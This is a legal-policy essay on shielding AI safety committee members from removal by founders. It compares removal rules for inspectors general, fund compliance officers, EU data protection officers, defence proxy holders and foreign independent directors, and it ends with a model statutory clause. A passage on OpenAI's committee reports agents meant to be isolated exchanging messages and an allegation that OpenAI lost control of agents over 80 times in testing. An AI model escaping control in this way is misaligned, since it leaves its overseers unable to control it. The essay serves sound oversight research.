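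A state could therefore appoint members to an AI safety panel and protect them, if its own constitution and any federal law overriding state AI rules allowed it. The federal guarantee of due process would still apply. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), the Supreme Court agreed that Alabama's optometry board could not fairly judge optometrists who worked for a chain, because the board's members were independent practitioners who stood to gain the chain optometrists' business. A state panel drawn from one AI company's competitors could face the same objection.

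### What notice did for the inspectors general

Even a valid protection can fail in practice. During Trump's first term, the President dismissed inspectors general, citing only a loss of confidence. The law already called for 30 days' notice to Congress before a removal. In 2022, according to the legal news site Law & Crime, Congress responded by also requiring a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons." The amendment did not limit what those reasons could be, so the President could still remove an inspector general over a disagreement if he explained it in advance.

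On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump fired 17 inspectors general. They included all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general, and the eight who later sued received identical two-sentence emails citing "changing priorities," according to an Associated Press report carried by AccessWDUN (2025). Congress received no notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* records that the departments then cut off the inspectors' access to their devices, networks and buildings.

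Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can't be reinstated despite Trump's 'obvious' law breaking, court decides* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes found it obvious that the President had broken the law but refused to reinstate anyone. A court normally orders reinstatement only if the plaintiff would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Trump could have removed the inspectors lawfully after 30 days, so the violation had shortened their time in office by about a month. Reyes had called their arguments for reinstatement "compelling," according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*, but thought precedent left her no choice. The Senate had also confirmed some of their successors by the time she ruled.

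Reyes postponed the question of back pay until the Supreme Court had decided *Slaughter*. In July 2026 the parties were preparing to ask for a final judgment, and the docket listed no appeal as of 20 July. A year and a half after the emails, the inspectors had not won reinstatement or any money.

The same thing could happen under a weak company statute. Suppose a law required a founder to give safety committee members 30 days' notice and written reasons, and the founder ignored it and replaced all three members on the day they delayed a release. A judge following Reyes's reasoning would find a violation and might award a month's fees, a very small cost to a company with billions of dollars in sales waiting. A notice requirement helps only if removal without notice has no legal effect, or if the law also limits the grounds for removal.

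Cook did better partly because the statute required cause, so the President could not simply repeat the removal after a month. A court also acted within a few weeks, before anyone had taken the seat, and its order kept her in office during the case. The Supreme Court said that without such orders, a President could keep a governor out for a very long time while the lawsuit continued. Slaughter also won an order to return to work, but the justices suspended it and later ruled her removal protection invalid. A company statute should therefore state that a member whose removal is challenged keeps the seat until a court decides. How a private member could enforce that rule is a question of remedies.

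A founder who could choose the stand-in for a suspended committee member would gain much of what outright removal offers, because temporary appointees have little security. Government Executive reports that Trump replaced the acting heads of three inspector general offices, including René Rocque at the Education Department, who had told Congress that officials were obstructing an investigation.

### Empty seats

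The President or the Senate can also disable a protected body without removing anyone, by leaving its seats empty. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, and by statute its three members were removable only for cause. The board needs two members to decide a case. As members left and the Senate did not confirm new ones, it went without a quorum from January 2017 until March 2022, and for the last three of those years it had no members. More than 3,000 appeals piled up.

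A body that acts with too few members may have its decisions overturned. In *New Process Steel v. NLRB* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could not act with only two of its five seats filled. By then, the two members had decided almost 600 cases. Some people support quorum rules because they can restrain whoever makes the appointments. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require quorums at more agencies, so that the Senate could stop an agency from acting by refusing to confirm the President's nominees.

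In a company, the effect of an empty seat depends on what happens when the committee does nothing. Suppose a committee of three needs two members for a decision. One resigns, another's term ends, and a board loyal to the founder fills neither seat. If the company may release a model unless the committee objects, the remaining member cannot block a release, and the founder has not had to remove anybody. If the company needs the committee's approval, the founder has a strong reason to fill the seats, though a resignation or an illness could also leave a careful company unable to release a model.

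The second rule is safer, and a few additions would make it workable. Members could stay on after their terms end until successors arrive, as FTC commissioners do. If a seat stayed empty for thirty days, the remaining members or an independent outsider could appoint a temporary member, who would have the same protection from removal as a permanent one. The law should also keep any existing delay in force while the committee lacks a quorum, or a single resignation could end the delay and allow the model's release.

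## Where the committee sits: on the board, on the staff or outside the company

Shareholders elect a company's directors, but they don't vote on its employees or on who runs a separate organisation. A law that protects a committee of directors therefore has to limit shareholders' votes, while a law that protects employees or outsiders mostly limits somebody else, such as a chief executive or a nonprofit's board. Moving the committee off the board removes much of the conflict with section 141(k), but people further from the board tend to know less about the company or have less power to stop it.

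### Directors

A committee of directors starts with more authority than one made up of staff or outsiders. Delaware law lets it use nearly all of the board's powers and gives every director the right to inspect the company's records for purposes related to the job. Managers therefore have no good legal grounds for keeping a bad test result from a director.

Directors are also the people a founder can remove most easily. The founder can do it by written consent, and the other directors can drop them from the committee or take back the power the board delegated to it. To protect them, a statute must void any shareholder vote to remove a member without cause, and bar the board from ending a member's committee seat or lifting a delay the committee has imposed. Without the last rule, the board could overrule the committee without removing anyone.

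Directors of an ordinary Delaware company owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, so a founder could accuse a committee member on the board of sacrificing shareholders to protect people outside the company. Courts give directors a lot of room, and a member could usually defend a delay as a way to avoid lawsuits and lost customers. That defence is weaker when the company would never have to pay for the harm. OpenAI's 2025 settlement avoids this problem by making the mission the only consideration on safety matters, and a statute could impose a similar duty on every safety committee. However, this would take more from shareholders and add to their constitutional complaint.

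### Employees whom only the board can dismiss

Protecting employees interferes much less with shareholders because it restricts the managers who hire and fire. A state can also usually apply its own employment law to people who work in the state, wherever the company is incorporated. American investment funds have worked under a rule of this kind since 2004.

A mutual fund typically has no employees. An investment adviser runs it for a fee, and the adviser's own staff used to check whether the fund obeyed the law. In 2003 regulators found that some advisers had let favoured investors trade rapidly in and out of funds at other investors' expense. When the SEC adopted Rule 38a-1 that December, it said compliance staff had objected to some of this trading but executives had overruled them "because of business considerations." Some of those staff may have had no access to the fund's directors,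 or felt unable to approach them.

The rule makes each fund appoint one chief compliance officer who answers to the fund's board. Under the 2016 Code of Federal Regulations text, which FindLaw still carried in 2026, only the board can remove the officer, and a majority of its independent directors must approve. The officer's appointment and pay need the same approval. The SEC expects the directors to check that managers have not withheld a customary bonus or cost-of-living rise to punish the officer for reporting a failure. The officer gives the board a written report every year and meets the independent directors at least once a year without management present. The rule also forbids the fund's officers, directors, employees and adviser to coerce or mislead the officer.

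The officer serves "at the pleasure" of the board, which can end the appointment because it has lost confidence and does not have to prove cause. The SEC saw this as an advantage because an officer who hid a problem from the directors would risk losing the job. At an AI company with the same rule, the chief executive alone could not fire safety staff for delaying a release or quietly cut their bonuses, but the staff would lose their jobs if the independent directors agreed with the chief executive.

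The rule also suits funds better than founder-controlled companies, because a fund's investors hold its votes and the adviser seldom owns enough shares to choose the directors alone. A founder with 60% of the votes could replace the independent directors and, within the same week, ask their successors to dismiss the safety staff. The successors would have to qualify as independent, but a well-connected founder could find such people without much difficulty. A statute that borrows the fund rule therefore needs to either protect the independent directors too or require consent from someone the founder cannot replace.

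Protection for an employee on the committee should cover their job as well as their committee role. The SEC's Rule 38a-1 covers removal of a fund's compliance officer from their responsibilities at the fund. The SEC expected many of these officers to be employees of the fund's adviser, often the adviser's own compliance chief, but it gave the adviser's compliance chief no comparable protection. An AI company under a rule with the same wording might argue that it had ended a person's employment but left them on the safety committee.

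The strongest argument for using employees is that they hear what is happening inside the company. Fund companies lobbied to keep their existing compliance managers without board approval, and the SEC refused. But it also declined to require that a fund's compliance officer work only for the fund. It thought an officer outside the adviser would depend on information filtered through the adviser's senior managers instead of hearing directly from the trading desk, and that managers would be unlikely to consult an outsider about a decision they were still considering. Similarly, an engineer who works beside the people training an AI model may hear about a strange result the same day, while an outside committee may see it on a slide a month later, if at all.

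### Europe's data protection officers

The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires public bodies and many companies to appoint a data protection officer. The officer, who may be an employee or a contractor, advises on the law, monitors compliance and deals with the regulator. Article 38(3) forbids the organisation to instruct the officer on how to do these tasks, or to dismiss or penalise the officer for doing them. This is prohibited-reason protection, so the organisation can still dismiss the officer for an unrelated reason.

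Germany goes further by allowing an employer that must have a data protection officer to dismiss an employee in that role only for a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice. This protection lasts for a year after the role ends, so an employer cannot avoid it by taking away the title first.

In *Leistritz* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice considered whether the German rule was too strict. Leistritz, an engineering company, had dismissed its data protection officer in July 2018, less than six months after the appointment, because it was outsourcing its legal and data protection work. German judges held the dismissal invalid because outsourcing was not a serious enough reason. Leistritz argued that EU law protected officers only against dismissal for doing their job. The Court of Justice ruled that a member state may give more protection, as long as this does not undermine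 the GDPR's aims. A rule would undermine them if it protected an officer who was no longer qualified or did not do the job properly.

Under Article 38(3) alone, the officer would have had to prove that the outsourcing was a pretext. Under the stricter German rule, the company's stated reason did not justify the dismissal even if it was sincere. Safety committee members protected only by a rule like Article 38(3) would also have to prove pretext if a founder removed them on the grounds that the committee needed "more commercial experience."

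*X-FAB* (2023) concerned a data protection officer at the chipmaker X-FAB Dresden who also chaired the works council, the elected body that represents staff. The state data protection authority objected, and the company removed the officer from that post in 2017 and again, as a precaution, when the GDPR took effect in 2018. The Court of Justice again accepted Germany's stricter protection. It also held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another of their roles involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court later held that the works council chair could not normally do both jobs and that the removal was valid. An AI company could have the same problem if it put its head of product on the safety committee, because that person would be reviewing their own release plans.

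Europe's officers have strong protection but can only advise. If an officer warns that a plan breaks the law, the company can still go ahead, although it then has a record of the warning and an officer who talks to the regulator. Legislators may find it easier to protect an adviser than someone who can stop a product. A bill that protects employees on a safety committee and expects them to block releases has to give them that power expressly, because a Delaware board can withdraw any authority it has delegated to staff. The simplest way is to make release unlawful without the committee's approval. Without that power, members might have secure jobs but give advice that nobody has to follow. Employees punished for raising concerns may also have whistleblower claims, whatever their committee's powers.

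### OpenAI's committee at the nonprofit

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is outside OpenAI Group PBC, the company that sells ChatGPT. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company through special shares called Class N. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum of October 2025, only the nonprofit's board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself, issue more Class N shares or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors. The nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a material cut in its Class N rights. Its board may also choose to give up the Class N shares altogether.

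The committee's power to approve or halt releases comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's directors signed in September 2024 and from its contract with the company. The chair attends the company's board meetings and must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive, along with any extra information they get about safety. The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff, research and models it reasonably needs. If the two disagree about what the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board decides. The Delaware Department of Justice obtained matching conditions on the committee, its chair and the power over company directors.

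Investors in the company cannot vote anyone off this committee, because they do not elect the nonprofit's directors. They do have some power over the company's own board. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the company's charter lets a two-thirds vote of shareholders remove its directors, but shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. This gives investors more power than Delaware's default, under which only the nonprofit, as holder of the Class N shares, could have removed directors without cause. The power would be difficult to use, since the nonprofit held 26% of the ordinary shares after the restructuring. If the vote counts all those shares and the nonprofit opposes a removal, holders of about nine-tenths of the rest would have to support it.

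Several committee members have also sat on the company's board. If investors removed one of them from the board, that person would keep the committee seat, whereas a member of an ordinary board committee would lose both seats. This is the main advantage of putting the committee in another organisation.

The memorandum does not protect members from the nonprofit's own board, however. It addresses the divided loyalties of directors who sit on both boards through annual training in their duties. The attorneys general, who oversee charities, provide a partial check. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They could probably also object if the board dismissed a member to speed up a release. But they would not have to act, and the member would already have been removed.

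The best public evidence of how the committee works is the testimony that its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. Besides the two formal requests for delay, Kolter described many occasions when the committee delayed a model by asking for more information before its final review. The testimony is weak evidence of how secure the members are, since nobody has described a delay that the company fought. But because most of the delays came from requests for information, a law that protected members only when they formally blocked a release would leave much of their work unprotected.

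### What the committee could not see

Not For Private Gain reviewed the arrangement in September 2026. It credited the committee with those delays but doubted that the committee could oversee the company properly. In November 2025 the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff, according to *OpenAI*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who helped write the group's reports. Ten months later the group still found no sign of permanent staff, although the nonprofit had hired people to give away its money. The nonprofit also had no chief executive.

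The group's main example was the attack on Hugging Face. In May, two months before the attack, OpenAI staff noticed that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated were exchanging messages, but they did not understand what this meant. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about it. In November the California Attorney General alleged that OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. A part-time committee that depends on the company to tell it about such incidents is in much the same position that the SEC predicted an outside compliance officer would be in. The incidents also happened during testing, but the committee's clearest power is to stop a release.

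The critics also complained that the boards overlap. In July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY to both boards (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*) instead of naming the second separate director that the memorandum requires. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. The nonprofit also has a reason to want growth, because besides its 26% stake, it will receive more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain had warned in 2025 that this might tilt the committee towards speed. An outside body that owns a large part of the company is independent of the other shareholders, but it still gains when the company sells more.

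OpenAI has since answered some of this by appointing Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board and the committee, as he announced on 9 September. His announcement mentioned no seat on the company's board, so he may be the second separate director. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make it acceptable. California's complaint against OpenAI includes one sentence of the statement, attributed to "current and former employees." A board might well find such a colleague inconvenient, and under the memorandum the other directors could end his appointment by a vote.

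A statute that allows the committee to sit outside the company should give members fixed terms and bar the organisation that hosts them from removing them without cause. It should also require that most members have no seat on the company's board and no reward tied to its share price. The committee's approval right needs to survive a change in the company's structure. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contract will continue after a listing. Limits on the host matter as much as limits on investors, but neither would stop members from resigning under pressure, as most of the directors who fired Altman did in 2023.

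### Proxy holders at defence contractors

The committee can also stay on the board without overriding anyone's vote if the owner hands its votes to somebody else. The United States has long used this arrangement for defence contractors with foreign owners. A company that handles classified information needs a security clearance for its premises, and the government will not normally grant one to a foreign-controlled company until the owner's influence has been dealt with.

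For sensitive work, one solution is a proxy agreement. The owner keeps the shares and the profits but transfers the votes to proxy holders, who are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. The government must approve them. They join the board and run the business much as if they owned it, and they need the owner's consent only for a few large steps, such as selling the company, merging it, mortgaging its assets or filing for bankruptcy. They also sit on a permanent board committee responsible for protecting classified information, which is fairly similar to a safety committee.

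The owner cannot vote the proxy holders out, because they hold the votes. The agreements typically let the owner seek a proxy holder's removal only on narrow grounds, such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and only with the government's approval. The government must also approve the successor. An owner who dislikes a decision about classified work therefore cannot quickly replace the person who made it.

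This leaves section 141(k) intact. Shareholders can still remove directors, but the owner has agreed that someone else will cast the owner's votes. Owners accept this because they would otherwise lose their classified contracts. A law on frontier models could work similarly, allowing a model's release only if the founder has given independent holders the votes for the safety committee's seats. It could leave the founder with more control than the defence arrangement, which takes nearly all control away from the owner. A founder with 60% of the votes could still choose the other six directors on a board of nine and run everything except the safety review.

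The comparison has weaknesses. The government is the defence contractor's customer and owns the secrets, so it has far more leverage than it would have over a company selling chatbots. Foreign owners also have fewer sympathisers in Congress than American founders do. Proxy holders are poorly protected from the government, which can end an appointment by withdrawing the holder's security clearance. If an AI law let a federal agency approve the holders, it should not let the agency withdraw approval at will, because a President could then use the agency to remove members who are protected from the founder.

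### Outside members with staff inside the company

A drafter can combine these arrangements so that each covers a weakness in another. Suppose an independent trust chooses three outsiders to decide whether a model can be released, and five company employees work for them. The outsiders have fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. The employees have access to test results and training logs, and only the outsiders can dismiss them or change their pay, much as a fund's board controls its compliance officer's removal and pay.

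When the committee delays the March release, the founder can replace the whole board without changing the committee. The chief executive cannot fire the employee who found the problem. The company could still deny the committee money or computing time, so the law would have to guarantee its budget. The employees might also soften their reports if they hoped to go back to an ordinary job at the company, and Germany's extra year of protection would help with that.

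The drawback is that the company would contain a small organisation that management does not control. Executives would dislike this, with good reason if the employees were slow or withheld information. But shareholders would keep all their votes for directors, which makes this design much easier to defend in court than a protected board committee.

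## Setting terms, defining cause and choosing who decides

A removal clause must specify how long members serve, which failings justify early removal and who decides whether a member has failed. Israel, Japan, India and Germany have answered these questions for people who monitor companies on behalf of investors or employees. Their lawmakers faced the same problem, a shareholder with enough votes to dismiss anyone who opposes it, although they were not thinking about dangerous products.

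### Rules in four countries

Israel's rule on external directors is the closest to for-cause protection for a safety committee. A public company there must have at least two external directors, who cannot have recent ties to the company or its controlling shareholder. Israel Desks' *The US-Israel Legal Review 2026* (2026) reports that this was still the law in 2026, although some companies can opt out. Under the *Israel Companies Law*, external directors serve three-year terms, and neither the board nor the shareholders can end a term early except for permanent inability to serve, conviction abroad for offences such as bribery, loss of a qualification for the post, or breach of the duty of loyalty to the company.

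If the board concludes that an Israeli external director has lost a qualification or broken the duty of loyalty, it must call a shareholders' meeting, present its reasons and let the director respond. Removal takes the same majority as appointment, so the controlling shareholder normally needs support from other shareholders. Any director or shareholder can also ask a court to remove the director on either ground. Israeli directors owe a duty of care too, but breaking it is not a ground for removing an external director. According to *Corporate M and A 2026* (Platt, Shapira and colleagues, 2026), a proposed amendment would replace the two external directors with a majority of independent ones.

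Japan requires a larger vote to remove company auditors instead of listing the grounds for removal. Many Japanese companies have these auditors, called kansayaku, whom shareholders elect to check on the directors. Kansayaku serve four years and directors two, according to the Japan Audit & Supervisory Board Members Association's *Japan's Audit & Supervisory Board Member System* (2024). Under Japan's Companies Act, shareholders can dismiss a director by a simple majority, but dismissing a kansayaku takes two-thirds of the votes at the meeting. Shareholders need no reason in either case, though anyone they dismiss without justifiable grounds can claim damages.

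Kansayaku also have some control over who joins them, because the board needs their consent before it proposes a candidate. A kansayaku who resigns and the colleagues who remain can all attend the next shareholders' meeting and express a view. Where a founder holds 60% of the votes, the founder would be the main audience for those views, so a safety law would do better to require that the departing member's statement go to a regulator.

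India had a weaker rule until 2022, and the best-known example of its weakness is the removal of Nusli Wadia, an industrialist and independent director of three companies in the Tata group, one of India's largest. In October 2016 the group's holding company, Tata Sons, ousted its chairman, Cyrus Mistry. Wadia and a few other independent directors of Tata Chemicals backed Mistry to stay on as chairman there, and Tata Sons then moved to remove both Mistry and Wadia from all three boards, according to Scroll.in's *Tata Steel shareholders vote out independent director Nusli Wadia* (2016). Wadia denied acting in concert with Mistry and said he was really being removed for his independence of "mind and action."

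Tata Sons bought another 50 million shares in Tata Motors on 13 December, nine days before that company's vote. Minority shareholders asked the Bombay High Court to stop the controlling shareholders from voting, but the court refused, Business Standard (2016) reported. A simple majority was then enough to remove Nusli Wadia. On 21 December Tata Steel's shareholders removed him after 37 years on its board, according to Business Standard. The vote was 90.80% to 9.20%, on a turnout of about 64% of the shares, according to The Morung Express' *Nusli Wadia removed as Tata Steel director*. Tata Motors' shareholders removed him on 22 December with 71.20% of the votes, according to Business Today's *After Tata Steel, Nusli Wadia voted out of Tata Motors board* (2016). Tata Chemicals' shareholders removed him on 23 December.

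Since January 2022, Indian listed companies have needed a special resolution, which requires 75% of the votes cast, to appoint, reappoint or remove an independent director. The rule is in *Obligations with respect to independent directors*, part of the securities regulator's listing regulations. The Tata Steel vote would have met that threshold, but the Tata Motors vote would not. India's company law limits independent directors to two consecutive terms of up to five years each.

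The higher bar also meant that just over a quarter of the votes could block an appointment, so in November 2022 the regulator added another route. A candidate who falls short of 75% still gets the seat with a majority of all votes and a majority of the public shareholders' votes. Shareholders can later remove that director only by the same two majorities. Experts in BQ Prime's *SEBI rules to counter promoter impasse in hiring, firing independent directors* say the change mainly helps companies whose controlling shareholders have reached an impasse.

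In Germany, a supervisory board member's term can last about five years. Shareholders can remove a member they elected without cause, but they need three-quarters of the votes cast unless the company's bylaws set a different majority. A court can also remove a member for grave cause if a majority of the supervisory board votes to request it.

High thresholds protect a monitor from divided shareholders much better than from a founder. Suppose a founder holds 60% of the votes. If everyone votes, the founder needs another 15 percentage points to reach three-quarters. But Germany and India count only the votes cast, so if half the remaining votes go uncast, the founder has 60 of 80 votes, or three-quarters. Under Japan's two-thirds rule, the founder succeeds even if just a quarter of those votes go uncast. A law could count all outstanding votes, but a founder with as many as Elon Musk has at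 SpaceX would still meet the threshold. The protection from a threshold such as the two-thirds vote at Facebook therefore depends on how many votes the founder lacks, while a list of causes binds a founder with any number of votes.

### A say for minority shareholders

Bebchuk and Hamdani, two law professors who advised Israel's government on its rules, have proposed a version for controlled companies elsewhere. *Independent Directors and Controlling Shareholders* (2017) argues that independent directors have little reason to resist a controlling shareholder whose vote they need to get and keep their seats.

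Bebchuk and Hamdani separate appointment, re-election and early removal. For each, a lawmaker can give minority shareholders (everyone except the controller) no say, a veto or the sole decision, which makes 27 combinations. For at least two board seats, they would give the minority a veto over all three. They prefer a system in which both sides can veto the first appointment, the minority alone decides on re-election, and the minority has at least a veto over removal. Under that system, the controller has already accepted the director as qualified, and the director no longer needs to please the controller. Israeli law already lets minority shareholders re-elect an external director against the controller's wishes, up to a limit of three terms.

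Giving minority shareholders a vote on appointing directors achieves little if the controller can dismiss those directors at will. Britain's 2014 listing rules gave minority shareholders in controlled companies a separate vote on appointing and re-electing independent directors, but the controller could still remove those directors alone. Delaware's legislature has since changed its rules on controllers' dealings with their companies, so that approval by ordinary independent directors shields any such deal, except a buyout of the other shareholders, from close review in court. After this change, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2025) argued in *How to Control Controller Conflicts* that directors' approval alone should be enough only if minority shareholders had backed those directors' appointment, and only for decisions that do not need a shareholder vote by law.

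The proposal is an imperfect fit for a safety committee. Bebchuk and Hamdani want these directors to stop a controller from taking value from other investors, but to leave business strategy, which includes when to release a model, to the controller. Minority shareholders may also want a release more than the founder does. If a founder with 60% of the votes owns 10% of the shares, a delay that costs the company $1 billion costs the founder $100 million and the other shareholders $900 million. Some investors have further reasons to hurry. Microsoft, for example, has invested in OpenAI and also sells OpenAI's models to its own customers.

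Minority shareholders may not vote. Bebchuk and Hamdani cite research on Israeli institutional investors, such as pension funds, that did not vote on directors even when the law gave them a veto. A minority veto could still stop a founder from removing a committee member out of personal anger, so it is worth adding to a list of causes for removal, but it cannot replace the list.

### How long members serve

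The four countries' terms run from three years to about five. A longer term makes it harder for a founder to wait out a difficult member. It also keeps a poor member in place longer, and members' knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly. Four years seems a reasonable compromise because it covers many model releases and still lets a new owner change the committee within a foreseeable time.

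The members' terms should end in different years, so that a founder can't wait for a single date and then replace the whole committee. But a more careful owner would have to wait just as long to replace members. If the committee is made up of directors, the law must also lengthen their terms on the board to match.

Deciding whether members can serve again is harder. Few people can judge safety tests on a frontier model, and a ban on second terms makes them leave just as they have learned how the company works. But a member who hopes for a second term has a reason to please whoever grants it. Bebchuk and Hamdani note that a limit on service takes away the controller's power to reward a director with re-election. They add that a director who senses that re-election is unlikely may resign early to avoid embarrassment. They also cite a 2015 Delaware case about the fruit company Dole, whose controlling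 shareholder and a senior executive forced out an outside director for opposing the controller's share buyback plan. Israel reduces the problem by letting minority shareholders decide on renewal, but those shareholders have their own reasons to prefer a member who approves releases, and a single term is simpler.

Members limited to a single term will need other work afterwards, and the company could offer it. Israel therefore forbids a company to employ a former external director, or pay one for services, for two years. India makes an independent director who resigns wait a year before taking an executive post in the company or its group. Israel also regulates external directors' pay and bans extra payments, which leaves a company little room to reward decisions it likes. A safety law should copy Israel's rules on both later employment and pay.

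### What counts as cause

Any list of causes for removal should include misconduct, such as falsifying a report, and incapacity, such as being too ill to read test results. Loose terms are dangerous, such as the "gross inefficiency" on Delaware's traditional list. The German definition of cause would be worse to copy. A German supervisory board can dismiss a top manager early only for grave cause, but that includes a shareholder vote of no confidence, unless the shareholders' grounds are manifestly irrelevant. Under a similar definition, a founder who controls the vote could create cause to remove a committee member.

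Israel allows removal for disloyalty, and loyalty there includes acting for the company's benefit. A founder could therefore accuse a member of disloyalty for delaying a profitable model to protect outsiders. A bill that makes disloyalty a ground for removal should state that protecting the public is part of a member's duty.

A conflict of interest is a fair ground for removal, since a member with shares in a rival might delay a release for profit. Screening people before appointment prevents many of these disputes. Israel excludes anyone who had ties to the company or its controller in the previous two years. Japan's definition of an outside director, on the government's Japanese Law Translation site, excludes anyone who worked for the company or a subsidiary in the previous ten years. The AI industry is so young that a ten-year rule would exclude many of the best-informed candidates, so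 two years is probably enough.

Breach of confidentiality is the hardest ground to word. Members see security details and unreleased models, and a company needs to be able to remove a member who leaks them. But members also have to talk to outside testers and regulators, and a company can present almost any such conversation as a leak. By Tomek Korbak's account, OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he handled such conversations. Without exceptions for these conversations, a company could use this ground to get around the protections in the rest of the list.

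Poor judgement should not count as cause for removal. Shareholders can fairly argue that it should, since a member who is repeatedly wrong does real damage and few employers would keep such a person. But a needless delay and a wise one can look the same afterwards. Suppose one in five of the models that worry a committee is dangerous. A committee that delays all of them for more tests will look wrong four times out of five, even though it is doing its job properly.

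To remove a member for bad judgement, a court would have to decide how dangerous a model had been, with the company's engineers on one side and the committee's on the other. It could decide much more easily whether the member had attended the meetings and read the test results. Allowing removal for neglect therefore covers the worst cases without requiring a court to review the safety decision itself. It would not cover a diligent member who is always too cautious, and shareholders would have to wait for that member's term to end.

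### Who decides, and on what proof

A court is the most neutral judge of whether a member should be removed on these grounds. Judges regularly deal with bribery, conflicts of interest and leaks, and both sides can challenge the evidence. But courts can be slow. A public hearing might also reveal the company's secrets or a member's illness, so the law should allow closed sessions.

A regulator would know more about AI and might act faster. But after *Trump v. Slaughter*, a founder with political allies could use a federal agency to remove a member.

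Committee members see each other's conduct directly, and would notice long before a judge could that a colleague had stopped reading the papers. But if they could remove each other, two members of a three-person committee could expel the third for disagreeing with them. Germany avoids this by letting the supervisory board decide only whether to ask a court to remove a member. An American law could do the same, but it should let others apply too, because a committee full of the founder's friends would be unlikely to report one of its own. Israel lets any shareholder apply, which risks many weak cases. Germany lets shareholders apply only against certain supervisory board members, and only if they hold a tenth of the shares or €1 million of the company's capital. The one-tenth test would filter out most weak cases.

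The law must also set the standard of proof. In most civil cases in the United States, a party has to show that its claim is more likely true than not, but some cases require clear and convincing evidence, which means that the claim is highly probable. The higher standard is better for a committee whose members must be willing to oppose the person who may accuse them. It does make corrupt members harder to remove, because a member who takes a bribe will try to leave little evidence of it. But wrongly removing a good member does more harm than wrongly keeping a bad one. A bad member has one vote out of three until the term ends, while a wrongful removal shows every later member that a founder with a plausible accusation can win.

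### While a case is pending

A removal case may take months while a model waits for release. In Germany, the dismissal of a top manager takes effect immediately and stands until a final court ruling finds it ineffective. Under the same rule, a founder could dismiss a safety committee member, get the model released by a vote held in the member's absence, and only later lose the case. But if members kept their seats during the case, a person accused of selling secrets would still have access to them. A judge can weigh that risk in each case, and could suspend the member or only cut off access to the most sensitive files.

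The Bombay High Court took a middle course in the Tata dispute, letting the votes on removing Wadia go ahead but barring the three companies from filling the vacancies until further orders. Such an order stops a controlling shareholder from appointing a friendly replacement, but it doesn't keep the monitor in place. On a three-member committee that decides by majority, an empty seat could help the founder nearly as much as a friendly replacement.

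In India, a company has three months to replace an independent director who resigns or is removed by shareholders. At the request of a shareholder, a board member or the management, a German court can appoint a temporary supervisory board member after three months, or sooner if the matter is urgent. German companies can also avoid a vacancy by choosing a substitute at the same time as the member. If the member leaves early, the substitute takes the seat for no longer than the rest of the term.

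Substitutes suit a safety committee well because they are chosen before any dispute. But a founder who picks both people could pair a respected expert with a pliable substitute and then press the expert to resign. One solution, modeled on Japan's consent rule, is to require the other members to approve each substitute.

### A model clause

The clause below is for a three-member committee and assumes that Congress or Delaware enacts it. California would need to rewrite it as a condition of release.

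1. Each member of the safety committee serves a single term of four years. The first three members serve two, three and four years.
2. No act of the company, its directors or its shareholders ends a member's service on the committee, or on the board, before the term expires. Only the court may remove a member early.
3. The court may remove a member only if the applicant proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that the member:
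   - committed serious and deliberate misconduct in the role;
   - cannot do the work and is unlikely to be able to do it within six months;
   - took on a conflicting financial interest and kept it for thirty days after written notice;
   - knowingly disclosed confidential information and caused serious harm, unless the disclosure was to a regulator, a court, a lawyer or an evaluator working with the committee; or
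   - without good reason, missed more than half of the committee's meetings in a year or repeatedly voted without reading the evidence.
4. A safety decision made in good faith is not cause, even if it was mistaken.
5. The company's board, another member or holders of a tenth of the shares may apply to the court.
6. The member stays in office until the court rules, unless the court suspends the member to prevent immediate and serious harm.
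7. Each member has a substitute, whom the appointing body names at the start of the term with the other members' consent. The substitute serves during a suspension, and for the rest of the term if the seat becomes vacant.

"Single term" rules out reappointment. A drafter might make an exception for a substitute who has served only a few months, because otherwise good candidates will refuse to be substitutes. The shorter first terms make the seats come up in different years. A resignation does not change those years because the substitute serves only the rest of the term.

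"No act" covers a shareholder vote, a signed consent, a bylaw change and a board resolution. The words "or on the board" protect a member's directorship as well as the committee seat. If the committee belongs to a separate organisation, such as a nonprofit, the clause should name that organisation too. The law also needs to define "the court", which would be the Court of Chancery in a Delaware statute and a federal district court in an act of Congress.

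"Serious and deliberate" excludes a careless expense claim or a rude email. The six-month test lets a member recover from an operation without losing the seat, and a judge can apply it using medical evidence. "Took on" prevents the company from creating a conflict itself, for example by buying a stake in a member's employer and then complaining that the member had a financial interest in the company. The thirty days give an honest member time to sell an inherited shareholding.

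For confidentiality breaches, the word "knowingly" protects a member who sends a file to the wrong address. Requiring that the breach "caused serious harm" keeps the founder from searching old messages for a technical breach to justify removal. The exception for evaluators covers only those the committee works with, so a member cannot use it to give secrets to a friend at a testing company.

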